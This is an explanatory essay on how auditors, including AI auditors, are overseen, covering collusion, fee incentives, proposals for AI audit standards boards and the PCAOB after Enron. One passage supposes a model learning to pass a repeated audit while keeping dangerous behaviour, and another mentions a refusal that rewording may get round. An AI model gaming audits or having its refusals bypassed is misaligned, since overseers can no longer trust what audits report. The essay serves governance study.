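# Overseeing AI auditors: independence, collusion and uniform audit procedures

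## Why auditors need an overseer

An audit is an examination of a company, product or AI system against stated criteria, ending in a report that others rely on. The best-known kind is the yearly audit of a company's accounts. Other auditors measure emissions from factory chimneys or check how a manufacturer makes medical devices. A newer group tests AI systems, for example to find out whether a program that ranks job applicants favours one sex, or whether a large language model can help someone break into a computer network. In many of these fields, an overseer also monitors the auditors. It may be a standards body, which writes the rules auditors follow and in some cases admits, inspects and disciplines them, or a public agency with its own legal powers.

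Every audit involves three parties. The auditee is the company whose systems or practices are examined. The auditor is the outside person or organisation that carries out the audit and signs the report. The third party is the people who rely on the report, such as investors, lenders, customers, regulators, people who live near a factory, or applicants ranked by a program. They most need the report to be accurate, but they usually have no say in choosing the auditor.

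The auditee normally chooses and pays the auditor, for practical reasons. Those who rely on a report are many and scattered. Hardly any of them would gain enough from it to buy it alone, and each can read a report that someone else has bought. The auditee is a single party that holds the files and controls access, and it benefits from the audit, for example through a cheaper loan or a customer's trust. Much the same applies to AI audits. Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023) note in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* that a provider may want an audit because its users want assurance. They add that Japan had no statutory audit specifically for AI, so the auditor and the other parties had to settle an audit's purpose, scope and timing.

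In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) surveyed audit systems across American regulation and found that public agencies inspect nursing homes, while private auditors check children's toys. Whether the auditor is public or private typically determines whether the auditee pays for the audit. They also warn that the label "third party" does little to establish that an auditor is independent, since some people use it for consultants hired by the auditee.

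An auditor is independent when it has no financial, employment or other ties that would give it a reason to bias its findings. A fee from the auditee is such a tie, as the accounting profession has long admitted. The Cohen Commission, whose report the American accountants' institute published in 1978, called complete independence a practical impossibility for an auditor whom the client hires and pays (cited in Reynolds and Francis, 2000, *Does Size Matter*).

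### How a report comes out wrong

*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) gives a definition that helps to sort the failures. It defines audit quality as the chance, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both "discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report the breach". *Measuring audit quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, lists this as one of the two most cited definitions in the field. The chances of discovery and reporting multiply, so if an auditor finds 80% of serious faults and reports half of what it finds, readers learn of 40%. If it found every fault but still reported only half, readers would learn of 50%.

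Auditors need competence to find problems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government laboratory, tested face-recognition programs for years without measuring how their errors differed between demographic groups. It therefore missed that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Raji and colleagues attribute such failures to limited audit capacity, which rules about fees would not have fixed. The remedies for incompetence are training, better methods and a skills test that auditors must pass before they start work.

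Collusion in reporting is an understanding between auditor and auditee, spoken or tacit, that findings will be softer than the evidence warrants. The standard model of the spoken kind comes from the economist Jean Tirole's 1986 paper on collusion in organisations. An owner cannot see how productive a worker is and employs a supervisor to find out. Sometimes the supervisor finds proof that the worker has an easy job and could do it for less. The supervisor can hide the proof but cannot forge it. The worker makes more money if the proof stays hidden, and offers the supervisor a share for keeping quiet. To prevent this, the owner rewards the supervisor for handing over the proof with at least as much as the worker would pay for silence. The owner therefore has to pay more for honest supervision when the supervised party has more to lose.

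In Tirole's model, the bargain comes after the supervisor has monitored the worker. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add an earlier bargain, in which the worker pays the supervisor not to monitor. They show that the owner can ignore this earlier bargain if monitoring is likely to yield information cheaply. An auditor who buries a finding may leave traces of it in the working papers, but one who agreed not to look leaves only thin working papers, and the surest way to find out what is missing is to measure again.

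Deterring an explicit bargain of either sort calls for a better chance of detection, heavy punishment, and perhaps a reward for whoever reports it. Tacit leniency is harder to detect because nobody has agreed to anything. The auditor knows that the auditee will decide on next year's contract. The auditee can also apply pressure without asking for leniency, through opinion shopping, which means choosing, or threatening to choose, whichever auditor will give the most favourable report. Opinion shopping works best where auditors' methods differ so much that readers cannot compare their reports. There is no secret payment to discover, since the auditor's incentive is its ordinary fee. The remedy therefore has to change that incentive by changing who appoints the auditor, for how long, and what else it sells to the same company.

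An evaluator (an organisation that tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves) may charge nothing and still depend on the developer's goodwill to see the next model. The prospect of renewed access then gives it a reason to please the developer, as the prospect of a renewed contract does for a paid auditor. In every audit system that Raji and colleagues surveyed, the auditor had some way to get confidential information, whereas outsiders who examine AI products have struggled to get any.

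### Future fees

DeAngelo also explained what gives a client its hold over the auditor, in two 1981 papers whose argument Simunic and Stein (1986) set out and criticise in *On the economics of product differentiation in Auditing*. The first audit of a new client costs more than later ones because the auditor has to learn how the company works. Auditors competing for the client know that later years will be cheaper, so they bid below cost for the first year ("low balling") and expect to recover the loss from later fees that exceed the cost of the work. Economists call such a surplus a quasi-rent. The auditor loses it if the client changes auditors, so the client can threaten the auditor with a real loss. An auditor who earned only the going rate on every job could find other work and be no worse off. The client's hold comes from the profit still to come rather than from the low first fee,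 because the first-year loss has already been incurred whatever the auditor reports.

By the same reasoning, an auditor's other clients can help keep it honest. If it is caught pleasing one client, it may lose the others too, so the surplus it earns from all of them acts as a "collateral bond." A large firm has more surplus to lose and depends less on any single client, so DeAngelo concluded that larger auditors are more independent.

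Simunic and Stein doubted parts of the argument. They pointed out that nobody had shown by 1986 that the learning effect in auditing was large, and they found the link between a firm's size and its chance of *discovering* a breach "very vague". Both objections seem fair. The second matters more for AI, where a big accounting firm may have plenty to lose but little idea how to test a model. But the core of the argument holds without the learning effect, because it requires only that the client be worth keeping for some reason.

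### A worked example

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $0.4M a year from a client it expects to keep for five more years, so it has $2.0M at stake, ignoring interest. It finds a serious fault. If it reports the fault, the client has a 50% chance of dismissing the auditor, so reporting costs the auditor $1.0M on average. If it writes a soft report instead, it has a 10% chance of being found out and penalized $3M, an average cost of $0.3M. An auditor that cares only about money would therefore write the soft report.

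In general, honesty pays when

$$q \times F \times T < d \times P$$

where $q$ is the chance of dismissal after an adverse report, $F$ the yearly profit from the client, $T$ the number of years the auditor expects to keep it, $d$ the chance that someone detects a soft report, and $P$ the penalty. Change one number at a time and the auditor's choice flips at these points:

- the penalty exceeds $10M, since 10% of that is the $1.0M that honesty costs;
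- the chance of detection exceeds one third;
- someone other than the auditee appoints the auditor and the chance of dismissal falls to 10%, which brings the cost of honesty down to $0.2M.

Two smaller changes can also be enough when combined. A 20% chance of detection and a $6M penalty give the soft report an expected cost of $1.2M, though neither change would be enough alone.

An overseer can easily write a larger penalty into a rule, but a small auditor cannot pay a large one. If a firm's total assets are $2M, a $10M fine is in practice a $2M fine, and the chance of detection would have to exceed one half for honesty to be the more profitable choice. AI auditing is a young trade made up largely of small specialist firms, so the overseer has more reason to adjust the other terms.

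The same calculation can include DeAngelo's collateral bond. Suppose the auditor has ten other clients, each also worth $2.0M, and would lose half of them if exposed. Exposure would then cost $10M in lost clients on top of the $3M fine. This brings the expected cost of a soft report to $1.3M, enough to keep the auditor honest without an overseer raising that cost. With only two other clients, the total loss would be $5M and the expected cost $0.5M, so the auditor would issue the soft report.

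### Can reputation do the job alone?

Perhaps large firms already have so much to lose that nobody needs to oversee them. The American accountants' institute argued in 1997 that existing incentives were sufficient, and Reynolds and Francis found evidence for this. They studied local offices of the five largest accounting firms of the time, because a client that is trivial to the whole firm can be vital to the office that signs its report. Each firm's largest client made up less than 0.2% of the sales that the firm audited, whereas the average client made up about 8% of its office's total. From 6,747 US companies in fiscal 1996, they selected 2,439 with losses or negative cash flow, because an auditor might have to state doubt that such companies would survive the next year (a "going concern" report). Auditors issued 224 of these reports. The clients that mattered most to an office were more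 likely to receive one, though they should have been less likely to if the prospect of future fees made auditors lenient. These clients also had less room to adjust their earnings through accounting estimates. Reynolds and Francis attributed this to fear of lawsuits and lost reputation, and Francis sent the paper to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, as a comment on a rule it was about to adopt.

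Geng, Zhang and Zhou (2019) found evidence for the opposite view. They compared American cities that lost different amounts of competition between auditors when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal. More competition raised what the auditors' clients paid for bank loans, and the effect was stronger where the client mattered more to its auditor. They interpret this as evidence of a conflict of interest, with lenders trusting an audit report less when the company can easily switch auditors. Loan prices measure auditors' honesty only indirectly, but the lenders who set them had their own money at risk.

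Both findings can be true. Reynolds and Francis assumed that auditors report objectively on their smaller clients and asked whether the larger ones got easier treatment. If competition makes an office equally lenient with all its clients, that comparison will not detect it.

Reputation also can't discipline auditors until somebody or something exposes a bad audit. Reynolds and Francis cite earlier research in which offices lost clients after the SEC deemed their audits deficient. A bankruptcy six months after a clean report exposes an auditor without anyone's help. But a hiring program can turn away good applicants without any obvious sign of failure, so it may never expose its auditor. Detecting bad AI audits will probably depend mostly on someone whose job is to look for them.

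### The tools

An overseer's powers can each be tied to a term of the example.

| Tool | What the overseer does | What it changes in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Admits auditors to the work and can strike them off | Penalty: an auditor off the register loses every client. It can also screen for competence |
| Ban on other services | Forbids the auditor to sell consulting and the like to its auditee | Yearly profit at stake |
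| Cooling-off period | Sets a time that must pass before a person moves between working for an auditee and auditing it | Total at stake: the individual auditor no longer has a job offer to lose |
| Rotation | Requires a new auditor, or a new person leading the audit, after a set number of years | Years of profit at stake |
| Outside appointment | Picks the auditor, or has someone other than the auditee do so | Chance of dismissal |
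| Inspection | Reviews a sample of the auditor's finished work | Chance of detection; it can also reveal incompetence |
| Back-check | Has someone else repeat the auditor's own measurement | Chance of detection |
| Discipline | Fines, suspends or bars the auditor | Penalty |
| Disclosure | Publishes fees, audit reports or inspection results | Chance of detection, and the number of clients who leave after exposure |

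Because detection and penalty multiply, inspection and discipline each achieve nothing without the other in this calculation. Outside appointment instead reduces what the auditor gains from dishonesty. Some penalty is still needed, since honesty still costs the auditor $0.2M, but a modest one is enough. This is why the later experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, is so interesting.

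The ban on other services reduces what an auditor stands to lose by being honest. If the invented auditor also made $0.6M a year from consulting for the same client, honesty would cost it $2.5M, and the penalty would have to exceed $25M. The SEC adopted a rule in 2000 that dealt with auditors' investments in their clients, their employment ties and the other services they sold. *The Push for Auditor Independence* (Palmrose and Saul, 2001) describes how the rule prohibited certain consulting services and required public companies to disclose what they pay their auditor for audit and non-audit work. In December 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the SEC was evaluating whether to change its conflict-of-interest rules. According to the newsletter article *Auditor independence*, the SEC's chief accountant had spoken of the pressure on audit firms from their growing business alliances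 with AI companies.

Under mandatory rotation, the invented auditor should be honest near the end of its term. With less than a year and a half left, it has under $0.6M at stake and honesty costs it less than $0.3M, so honesty is the more profitable choice. *A Case Against Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation* (Aier, Jones and Schroeder, 2013) examined the final years of real engagements and found that auditors were more likely to issue going-concern opinions, but that companies were also more likely to have to correct those years' accounts later. Perhaps departing auditors put in less effort, or perhaps troubled companies change auditors more often, in which case both results are weak evidence about mandatory rotation. Replacing only the person who leads the audit is a milder measure because it shortens that person's horizon but not the firm's.

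Disclosure relies on readers and clients to act on what they learn, and some clients do. In a 2021 thesis, Erinc reports work with Angela Pettinicchio, which found that companies were more attracted to auditors with better results in the US audit regulator's inspections. That is the reverse of opinion shopping, but the companies that worry an overseer, those with something to hide, may well choose differently. It also matters who publishes the findings. Raji and colleagues give the case of HireVue, a maker of hiring software that commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. HireVue controlled publication, and conflicting accounts of the findings followed.

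## The proposal for an AI audit standards board

In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) propose a permanent body to write and keep revising the rules for AI audits. They distinguish AI standards, which specify what a developer's system must do, from AI audit standards, which specify how an auditor should examine it. The board would mainly write audit standards.

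The 2024 preprint of *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, by Manheim, Martin and colleagues, called the creation of auditing standards "actively harmful". The journal version says only that current approaches can be. The milder claim is easier to defend, because the proposed board would also create standards.

### Why fixed standards fail

Manheim and colleagues doubt that a standard written today will be good enough in a year. They point out that in less than a year OpenAI moved ChatGPT from the GPT-3.5 model to GPT-4 and then let it read and generate images. A standard written for a text chatbot would have given auditors no instructions for images.

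A standard can also go out of date while the model stays the same. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT ran several copies of a language model together to pursue longer plans. No internal audit had tested for this, and people had assumed that models that only output text could not carry out projects with several stages. A model that writes code may be no use to a bioterrorist until somebody releases better biological design software.

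If the questions in a fixed test become public, they can end up in a model's training data, and readers can then learn little from a high score. Private access can do similar damage. OpenAI had undisclosed access to the questions and many of the answers in FrontierMath, a mathematics test from the research organisation Epoch AI. Numerical limits are also a problem when improvement costs money. If a rule caps a system's racial bias, for example, the developer has a reason to stop reducing it once it is just under the cap.

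Academics, governments and AI companies keep publishing standards that overlap or conflict, and nobody has the authority to declare any of them obsolete. This seems the best reason to want a board and not just a better standard, since a better standard with no authority behind it would be just one more competing standard.

The board could issue guidance on new models without rewriting its rules for each one. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules, gives guidance when new accounting questions come up. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American workplace-safety agency, writes letters explaining how its requirements apply to new cases. But Manheim and colleagues, who give these examples, also note that standards and regulation have failed to keep up with digital securities, even though the National Institute of Standards and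 Technology routinely updates its cryptography standards. This weakens their case, since a permanent body can evidently be too slow as well.

### Process, culture and the board's discretion

The proposal calls for auditors to examine how a company builds its systems as well as the finished product, for the industry to change its attitude to safety, and for a board to have the discretion to adapt audits instead of setting one procedure for everyone.

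Auditors need to examine the development process because the finished model may not reveal what went into it. For example, an attacker can tamper with training data without leaving a visible trace. Auditors would therefore check how the company collects data, test versions of the model saved during training, and continue monitoring after release. Developers would also record before training what they expect the model to be able to do, so that the auditor could compare this forecast with the result. A model that does much more than predicted deserves a closer look, even if it passes every test.

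Manheim and colleagues also want developers to keep audits separate from development. If a company's own team repeatedly tests a model against the same simple audit, the model might learn to pass the audit while keeping the dangerous behaviour, which would make a bad audit worse than none. They treat this as a possibility rather than an established result.

The argument about culture comes from nuclear power and aviation, where a serious accident is a business disaster, so companies have reason to act on what auditors tell them. A company that sees the audit as an obstacle will hide problems or fix as little as it can. Auditors would survey employees about the risks they see, read the company's register of known risks, and check whether it has a clear procedure for stopping a training run. The American aviation regulator already includes employees' views of safety in its assessments. This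 is the vaguest part of the proposal, and a board can't make a company care about the answers to a survey it requires. Manheim and colleagues hope companies will accept standards they helped to write.

The board would have discretion because different AI models and uses need different audits. Manheim and colleagues therefore want a standards body, "not standard audits". Without standard audits, readers will find it harder to compare results between companies.

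### Secret agreements and repaired failures

Manheim and colleagues accept that auditors may work inside an AI company and sign a confidentiality agreement, since free access to the engineers improves the audit. But they insist that the agreement be public, so readers know what the auditor may not tell them.

A single auditor can hardly get a company to agree to publication, because the company can hire someone less demanding. If a standard requires every auditor to publish its agreement, the company gains nothing by switching. In the earlier worked example, this means that asking for publication no longer raises the auditor's chance of dismissal.

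They also demand that auditors report failures even after the company has fixed them. They compare this with auditing company accounts. If a company misleads its auditor and then corrects the false figure, the auditor still has reason to doubt the remaining figures, and readers should know. Similarly, if an auditor finds that a model gives dangerous instructions and the developer trains it to refuse before release, the model may still be able to give them, and a user might obtain them by rewording the request or training the model further. A report that mentioned only the final refusal would mislead its readers. It would also keep other developers from learning what went wrong and how the company dealt with it.

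By the same logic, auditors should expect records of failures that the company caught itself, and worry if there are none. Manheim and colleagues criticise OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework on these grounds. Under it, the company responded to a high-risk finding by adding safeguards until it could argue that the risk was below a threshold it had set itself. Manheim and colleagues would still let auditors keep secret any safeguards that would stop working if people knew about them.

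American law takes the opposite approach to accounting firms. As Raji and colleagues describe, when inspectors find defects at a firm, the regulator does not publish those the firm fixes within 12 months. This gives firms a reason to fix defects, but readers are not told about them. Manheim and colleagues' rule keeps readers informed, though it also gives a company a reason to keep auditors out until its model appears free of defects. The rule should therefore work best where the law requires the audit and sets its timing. Where audits are voluntary, it could lead developers to invite auditors later or less often.

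### Principles against rules

An audit standard can set rules, which specify exactly what the auditor must check, or principles, which state the aim and leave the method to judgement. Manheim and colleagues prefer principles. Suppose a rule requires developers to disclose whether they used a particular safety test. A company can run that test, report it, and ignore a better test that comes out later. If the standard instead requires openness about safety testing, the company can use the better test, and the auditor can explain where its methods fall short.

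They cite Peytcheva and colleagues (2014) and Schipper (2003) for the claim that principles also lead to better auditing. But Raji and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Carcello, Vanstraelen and Willenborg (2009), who studied going-concern reports in Belgium. After the audit standards there shifted towards more rule-based procedures, auditors made fewer errors and became more independent.

A plausible reason for the Belgian result is that an auditor with a strict rule can tell an unhappy client that the rule leaves no choice, whereas under a principle the client can argue about how to apply it. But Raji and colleagues also report that very detailed standards can encourage auditors to tick boxes and leave them poorly prepared for unusual cases.

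DeAngelo distinguishes between discovering a fault and reporting it. A sensible board might set principles for discovery, because auditors of a fast-changing technology need to choose and replace their tests, and strict rules for what goes in the report, because the client may persuade the auditor to leave a fault out. Manheim and colleagues come close to this position without stating it. Their two disclosure demands are rules, and they accept that some mixture of rules and principles is inevitable and wise. Their possible principles include openness about training, advance registration of training details, commitments to particular safeguards at each stage of release, and outside verification. The board would add minimum rules and adapt them to individual cases.

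### What Manheim and colleagues leave open

The proposal leaves the board's structure, governance and funding to a coalition of AI companies, auditors, regulators and international agencies. The coalition would also decide whether the board should only publish standards or also accredit auditors, and whether it should run some tests itself or only collect audit results.

These choices determine whether the board could police auditors. A board that only published standards would not change the fees or the penalty in the earlier example. It might make soft reports a little easier to spot, because readers could check a report against the standard. A board that accredited auditors could also withdraw accreditation, and a dishonest auditor might then lose all its clients.

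FASB writes the rules for company accounts, as NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024) explains. A separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), sets auditing standards and registers, inspects and disciplines audit firms. Manheim and colleagues obscure this difference in their main example from accounting, where they say that FASB requires auditors to report misstatements. An AI board modelled on FASB would have none of the PCAOB's powers over auditors.

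### A board that could discipline auditors

In 2022, Raji and colleagues proposed a stronger overseer modeled on the PCAOB. Their audit oversight board would be either part of a public agency or a separate public-interest institution. It would monitor auditors and set the scope and standards of their work. It could also require auditors to rotate, discipline those who broke the standards, and bar auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit.

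They would also stop auditees from choosing their own auditors. A regulator or an accreditation body would choose the auditor, or a central fund would pay it. They don't expressly give this job to the oversight board, though it could presumably do it.

Some evidence supports each power. Garages that tested car emissions were more likely to pass cars that should have failed if they had more chances to sell the owner something else. Consultants whose firms sold a company other services recommended higher salaries for its chief executive. However, one study found that the prospect of selling other services did not affect the quality of experts' reports on takeovers. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits supports rotation, because it found that auditors were more lenient at places they had inspected before. But a new auditor has to learn the company, and it might take a long time just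 to understand a large platform's data on housing advertisements. Raji and colleagues let the board decide whether to require rotation, which seems right given the mixed evidence.

The proposal favours accreditation by a professional organisation over a government licence, because licences tend to reduce the supply of a service and demand for AI audits is likely to grow. Studies of American accountants also found that changes to licensing requirements made no meaningful difference to quality. Accreditation would be open to law firms, journalists and public interest groups as well as academics. An accredited auditor that sold an auditee's information to a competitor could lose its credentials.

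The board might also vet auditors before they get access to a company's systems. This could be the most attractive part of the scheme for auditors, and it would make losing accreditation a heavier punishment. Audit reports would go into a register, with at least a summary available to the public or to approved readers. This would prevent auditees from deciding alone what people hear about an audit, as HireVue did.

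Raji and colleagues acknowledge an important gap in the evidence, which is that the powers were tested one at a time even though they may depend on each other. For example, access may be worth little if the auditor isn't independent. The evidence is therefore stronger for the individual powers than for the full package.

### What NTIA recommended

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked the public how to hold AI companies accountable. It received more than 1,400 comments. Its *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024) made eight recommendations, including that federal agencies work with interested groups on guidelines for audits and auditors, and that they require independent evaluations of high-risk AI systems where needed.

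In its *Recommendations* chapter (2024), NTIA expects the work on guidelines to produce certifications for auditors. It says auditors should disclose their methods and their criteria for independence until they have agreed standards to follow. It also suggests a national register of AI audits. NTIA concedes that AI auditing may be too immature for the government to require audits of every high-risk system at once, but argues that requirements would help the field mature.

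*Financial Assurance*, which looks at what AI policy might borrow from the auditing of company accounts, lists boards "similar to the PCAOB" among ideas drawn from the public comments. The boards would train auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest. NTIA presents this as an idea for possible adoption and does not include it among its eight recommendations.

Even the milder programme would have been slow to set up. According to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024), NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, said a working audit system could take years to build and would need a new workforce of AI auditors. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation opposed the programme, saying in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024) that American businesses should hire more AI developers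 instead of more auditors and lawyers. She preferred voluntary frameworks because they adapt faster.

Manheim and colleagues also want adaptability, so the disagreement is about who controls the changes. They regard voluntary schemes such as Microsoft's Responsible AI Maturity Model as attempts to avoid regulation. A company that can revise its framework at will can tighten it as risks change or loosen it when it becomes inconvenient.

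### Can one board cover every use of AI?

An auditor of hiring software needs to know employment law, and an auditor of a medical program needs to know medicine. One board seems unlikely to understand both fields and the most capable general models too.

Manheim and colleagues propose three kinds of audit. The first would check any AI system against basic criteria for safety, ethics and openness. The second would examine how the company governs itself, with adjustments for its industry. The third would depend on how the system is used. For example, a program that designs dental implants should meet a higher standard than one that designs car parts, and a much higher standard than one that makes objects for online games. The preprint had suggested working groups for particular applications. General-purpose models are harder to place. Manheim and colleagues say that such a model might have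 to meet the standards of many fields if it can do high-risk work in them.

This answers the objection fairly well for a board that coordinates specialists and publishes what they agree on, but less well for the board that Raji and colleagues describe. To discipline the auditor of a medical program, the board must be able to tell a bad medical audit from a good one, and a general standard isn't enough for that. A board with disciplinary powers would need either many specialist inspectors or a narrower initial remit.

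### Should governments do the work themselves?

Manheim and colleagues want an independent board for AI, although several of the bodies they admire, including the American regulators of aviation and medicines, are government agencies. They think an independent board could change its guidance faster than a government can change its regulations. The board would also not belong to any single country, so both the people applying the EU's AI Act and the network of national AI safety institutes could use it.

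Raji and colleagues add the practical reason that agencies lack the staff and expertise to inspect AI systems on the necessary scale. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2022 US bill, would have given the Federal Trade Commission only 75 new posts. But a shortage of staff is also a reason to hire more. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* recommends that the government build its own capacity to evaluate AI and act as a backstop to ensure that independent auditors do adequate work. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, divide the work similarly: the law would require audits, professional auditors would carry them out according to set standards, and the government would oversee the auditors.

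An audit standards board can be a private body and still have government backing. The PCAOB is a non-profit corporation, but a statute created it, and the SEC approves its rules and budget. Without such backing, developers could ignore a private AI board's standards, even if they were excellent.

### Would the industry capture the board?

A board is captured when it comes to serve the companies it ought to restrain. Manheim and colleagues' plan risks this because they want AI companies to take an active part in setting standards. They recognize the danger and describe audits in chocolate production and mining that helped companies' reputations more than the people at risk. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* records similar public warnings about industry capture and "audit-washing", the use of weak audits to make a system look better than it is.

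Manheim and colleagues' remedy is to involve more people and work in the open. Regulators, members of the public and people harmed by AI would help write the standards, and could push for openness when auditors who depend on the companies would be afraid to. They also argue that capture would hurt the industry, since untrusted standards would lead to a public backlash and harsher laws. This appeal to self-interest is weak, because a company racing its competitors may care more about its next model than about a backlash years later. Manheim and colleagues themselves say that competition made AI companies abandon cautious practices such as the staged release of GPT-2.

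They admit that a board "would not, in and of itself, solve problems with regulatory capture". They claim only that if the board worked openly, everyone could see its progress. This has some value because outsiders could at least see a standard getting weaker and ask who wanted the change.

Large accounting firms, as well as AI companies, might capture the board. One of them, PwC, urged NTIA to treat the financial reporting system as the "gold standard" for AI. The advice may be sound, but large accounting firms would benefit from a board that copied their methods and qualifications, and small specialist evaluators might not.

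Much of the board's independence would depend on who funds it and who sits on it. If AI companies funded the board voluntarily, they could threaten to withdraw the money, which would give them the same hold over the board that a client has over its auditor. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, and a majority of members without ties to AI companies or audit firms would make it harder for either group to capture the board. Manheim and colleagues leave funding and governance to the coalition that would set up the board, and that coalition would include AI companies.

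## Company accounts: the US audit regulator created after Enron

In 2000, Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25M to audit its accounts and $27M for consulting and other services. Investors could see these figures because the SEC's 2000 rule required companies to disclose them. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600M since 1997, and in December it went bankrupt.

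Some of Andersen's partners had been uneasy about Enron's accounting. In February 2001 a group of them met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, and decided to do so. They noted in their record of the meeting that fees from Enron could reach $100M a year.

By DeAngelo's argument about large firms, Andersen should have been careful, because Enron brought in only about 1% of its American revenue and exposure put all the rest at risk. Clients did leave, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice because its staff had shredded Enron papers, and by the end of August 2002 it had stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to help. The risk of losing other clients didn't deter the people who made the decisions, likely because Enron was vital to the Houston partners who signed its audit, even though it was a small client for the firm.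 Reynolds and Francis had pointed to this problem when they chose to study offices instead of whole firms.

At the time, auditors regulated themselves. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants wrote the auditing standards, and the large firms reviewed each other's work. Deloitte reviewed Andersen in 2001 and passed it. Andersen announced the result a month after Enron's bankruptcy. In July 2002 Congress replaced these arrangements with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB.

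### How the PCAOB works

The PCAOB has five board members, whom the SEC appoints. Two of the seats are for accountants, so the profession can't hold a majority.

Any firm, US or foreign, must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a company listed in the United States. Registered firms must follow the PCAOB's auditing standards, which the SEC must approve.

The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years if it audits fewer. It currently inspects six firms every year. The PCAOB's chair expected its staff to inspect 930 audits in 2024, according to a fellow board member's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*. An inspection is weaker than a back-check because inspectors don't redo the audit. They read the working papers for parts of it and ask whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion.

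The firm sees a draft of the inspection report and has 30 days to challenge the findings before the board. It then has another 30 days to ask the SEC to review the final version. After that the PCAOB must publish the report, which makes it unique among American regulators that inspect companies, according to *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. The PCAOB publishes more than 150 reports a year. The public part describes the deficient audits without naming the clients. Criticisms of the firm's overall quality control system go in a separate part, the only part where defects stay secret if the firm fixes them within 12 months.

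The PCAOB can fine a firm that breaks the rules or revoke its registration, and it can also fine or bar individual auditors. The 2002 Act capped fines in the worst cases at $15M for a firm and $750,000 for a person, and the caps have since risen with inflation. The Act also keeps disciplinary cases secret until they end. According to National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, has complained that accounting firms "slow roll" their cases so that nobody hears of them for years. The secrecy makes the punishment lighter, since clients can't leave an auditor over misconduct they don't know about.

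The PCAOB gets most of its money from a levy on listed companies, which pay in proportion to their market value, and on brokers and dealers, whose auditors it also oversees. The SEC set the 2026 levy at $306.0M, with $280.3M from listed companies and $25.7M from brokers and dealers. Audit firms pay only small fees, so they can't leave the PCAOB short of money by withholding them.

The SEC approves the PCAOB's budget every year and can dismiss its board members. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act originally allowed dismissal only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010 in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*. These powers leave the PCAOB with very little independence from the SEC, although it is fairly independent of auditors.

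### The independence rules

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also reduced what an auditor can gain by pleasing a client. Among other things, an auditor may no longer keep the client's books, design its financial computer systems, value its assets or run its internal audit. Andersen had done internal audit work for Enron. An auditor may still give tax advice if the client's audit committee, a group of independent directors, approves it.

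The ban reduces the yearly profit at stake, but the audit fee remains. Even if the ban had removed all $27M of Andersen's other work for Enron, Enron would still have paid Andersen $25M a year for its audits.

The audit committee now also appoints the auditor and sets its fee. Before the Act, executives often did this, even though the auditor was checking their figures. The company still chooses and pays its auditor, so this is a weaker measure than having an outsider appoint one. But an executive who wants to replace the auditor over a finding now has to persuade the committee.

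The partner who leads a company's audit and the partner who reviews it must each hand over to someone else after five years. Congress also considered requiring companies to change audit firms, but only asked for a study of the idea.

The Act's cooling-off period lasts one year. A firm can't audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief or chief accountant worked for the firm on that company's audit during the previous year. The rule addresses auditors who go easy on a client in the hope of a job there, but it does much less about old friendships. Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, had come from Andersen about ten years before the collapse, so a one-year wait wouldn't have affected his later dealings with the firm.

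### Does inspection change audits?

The effect of inspections on audit quality is hard to test in the United States, because the PCAOB inspects every firm that audits listed companies, leaving no uninspected firms for comparison. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) instead compares foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Foreign companies listed in the United States also need a registered auditor, but some governments refused to let American inspectors in. Both groups of auditors had clients listed on the same American markets.

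Lamoreaux found no observable difference between the two groups before inspections began. Afterwards, the auditors that the PCAOB could inspect issued more going-concern opinions and reported more material weaknesses, which are serious faults in the checks a company runs on its own bookkeeping. Their clients also manipulated earnings less. The result held whether or not a country had its own audit regulator.

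The governments that kept inspectors out weren't chosen at random and may have differed from the rest in other ways. But the gap appeared only when inspections started, and any other explanation would have to account for that timing. This is some of the better evidence for oversight.

Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied the same foreign auditors' work for companies that weren't listed in the United States. Across 55 countries, these audits improved after the auditor's first PCAOB inspection, by more than they had under the threat of inspection alone. The PCAOB had no power to inspect these audits, so fear of being caught on them can't explain the improvement. More likely, the inspected firms changed how they worked for all their clients, which would mean that inspection made them more competent as well as more honest.

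Inspections reached different American auditors at different times, and Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015) used this in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* to study whether oversight made company accounts more credible. They measured how strongly share prices reacted to earnings news, on the reasoning that investors respond more to figures they trust. The reaction became stronger after oversight began.

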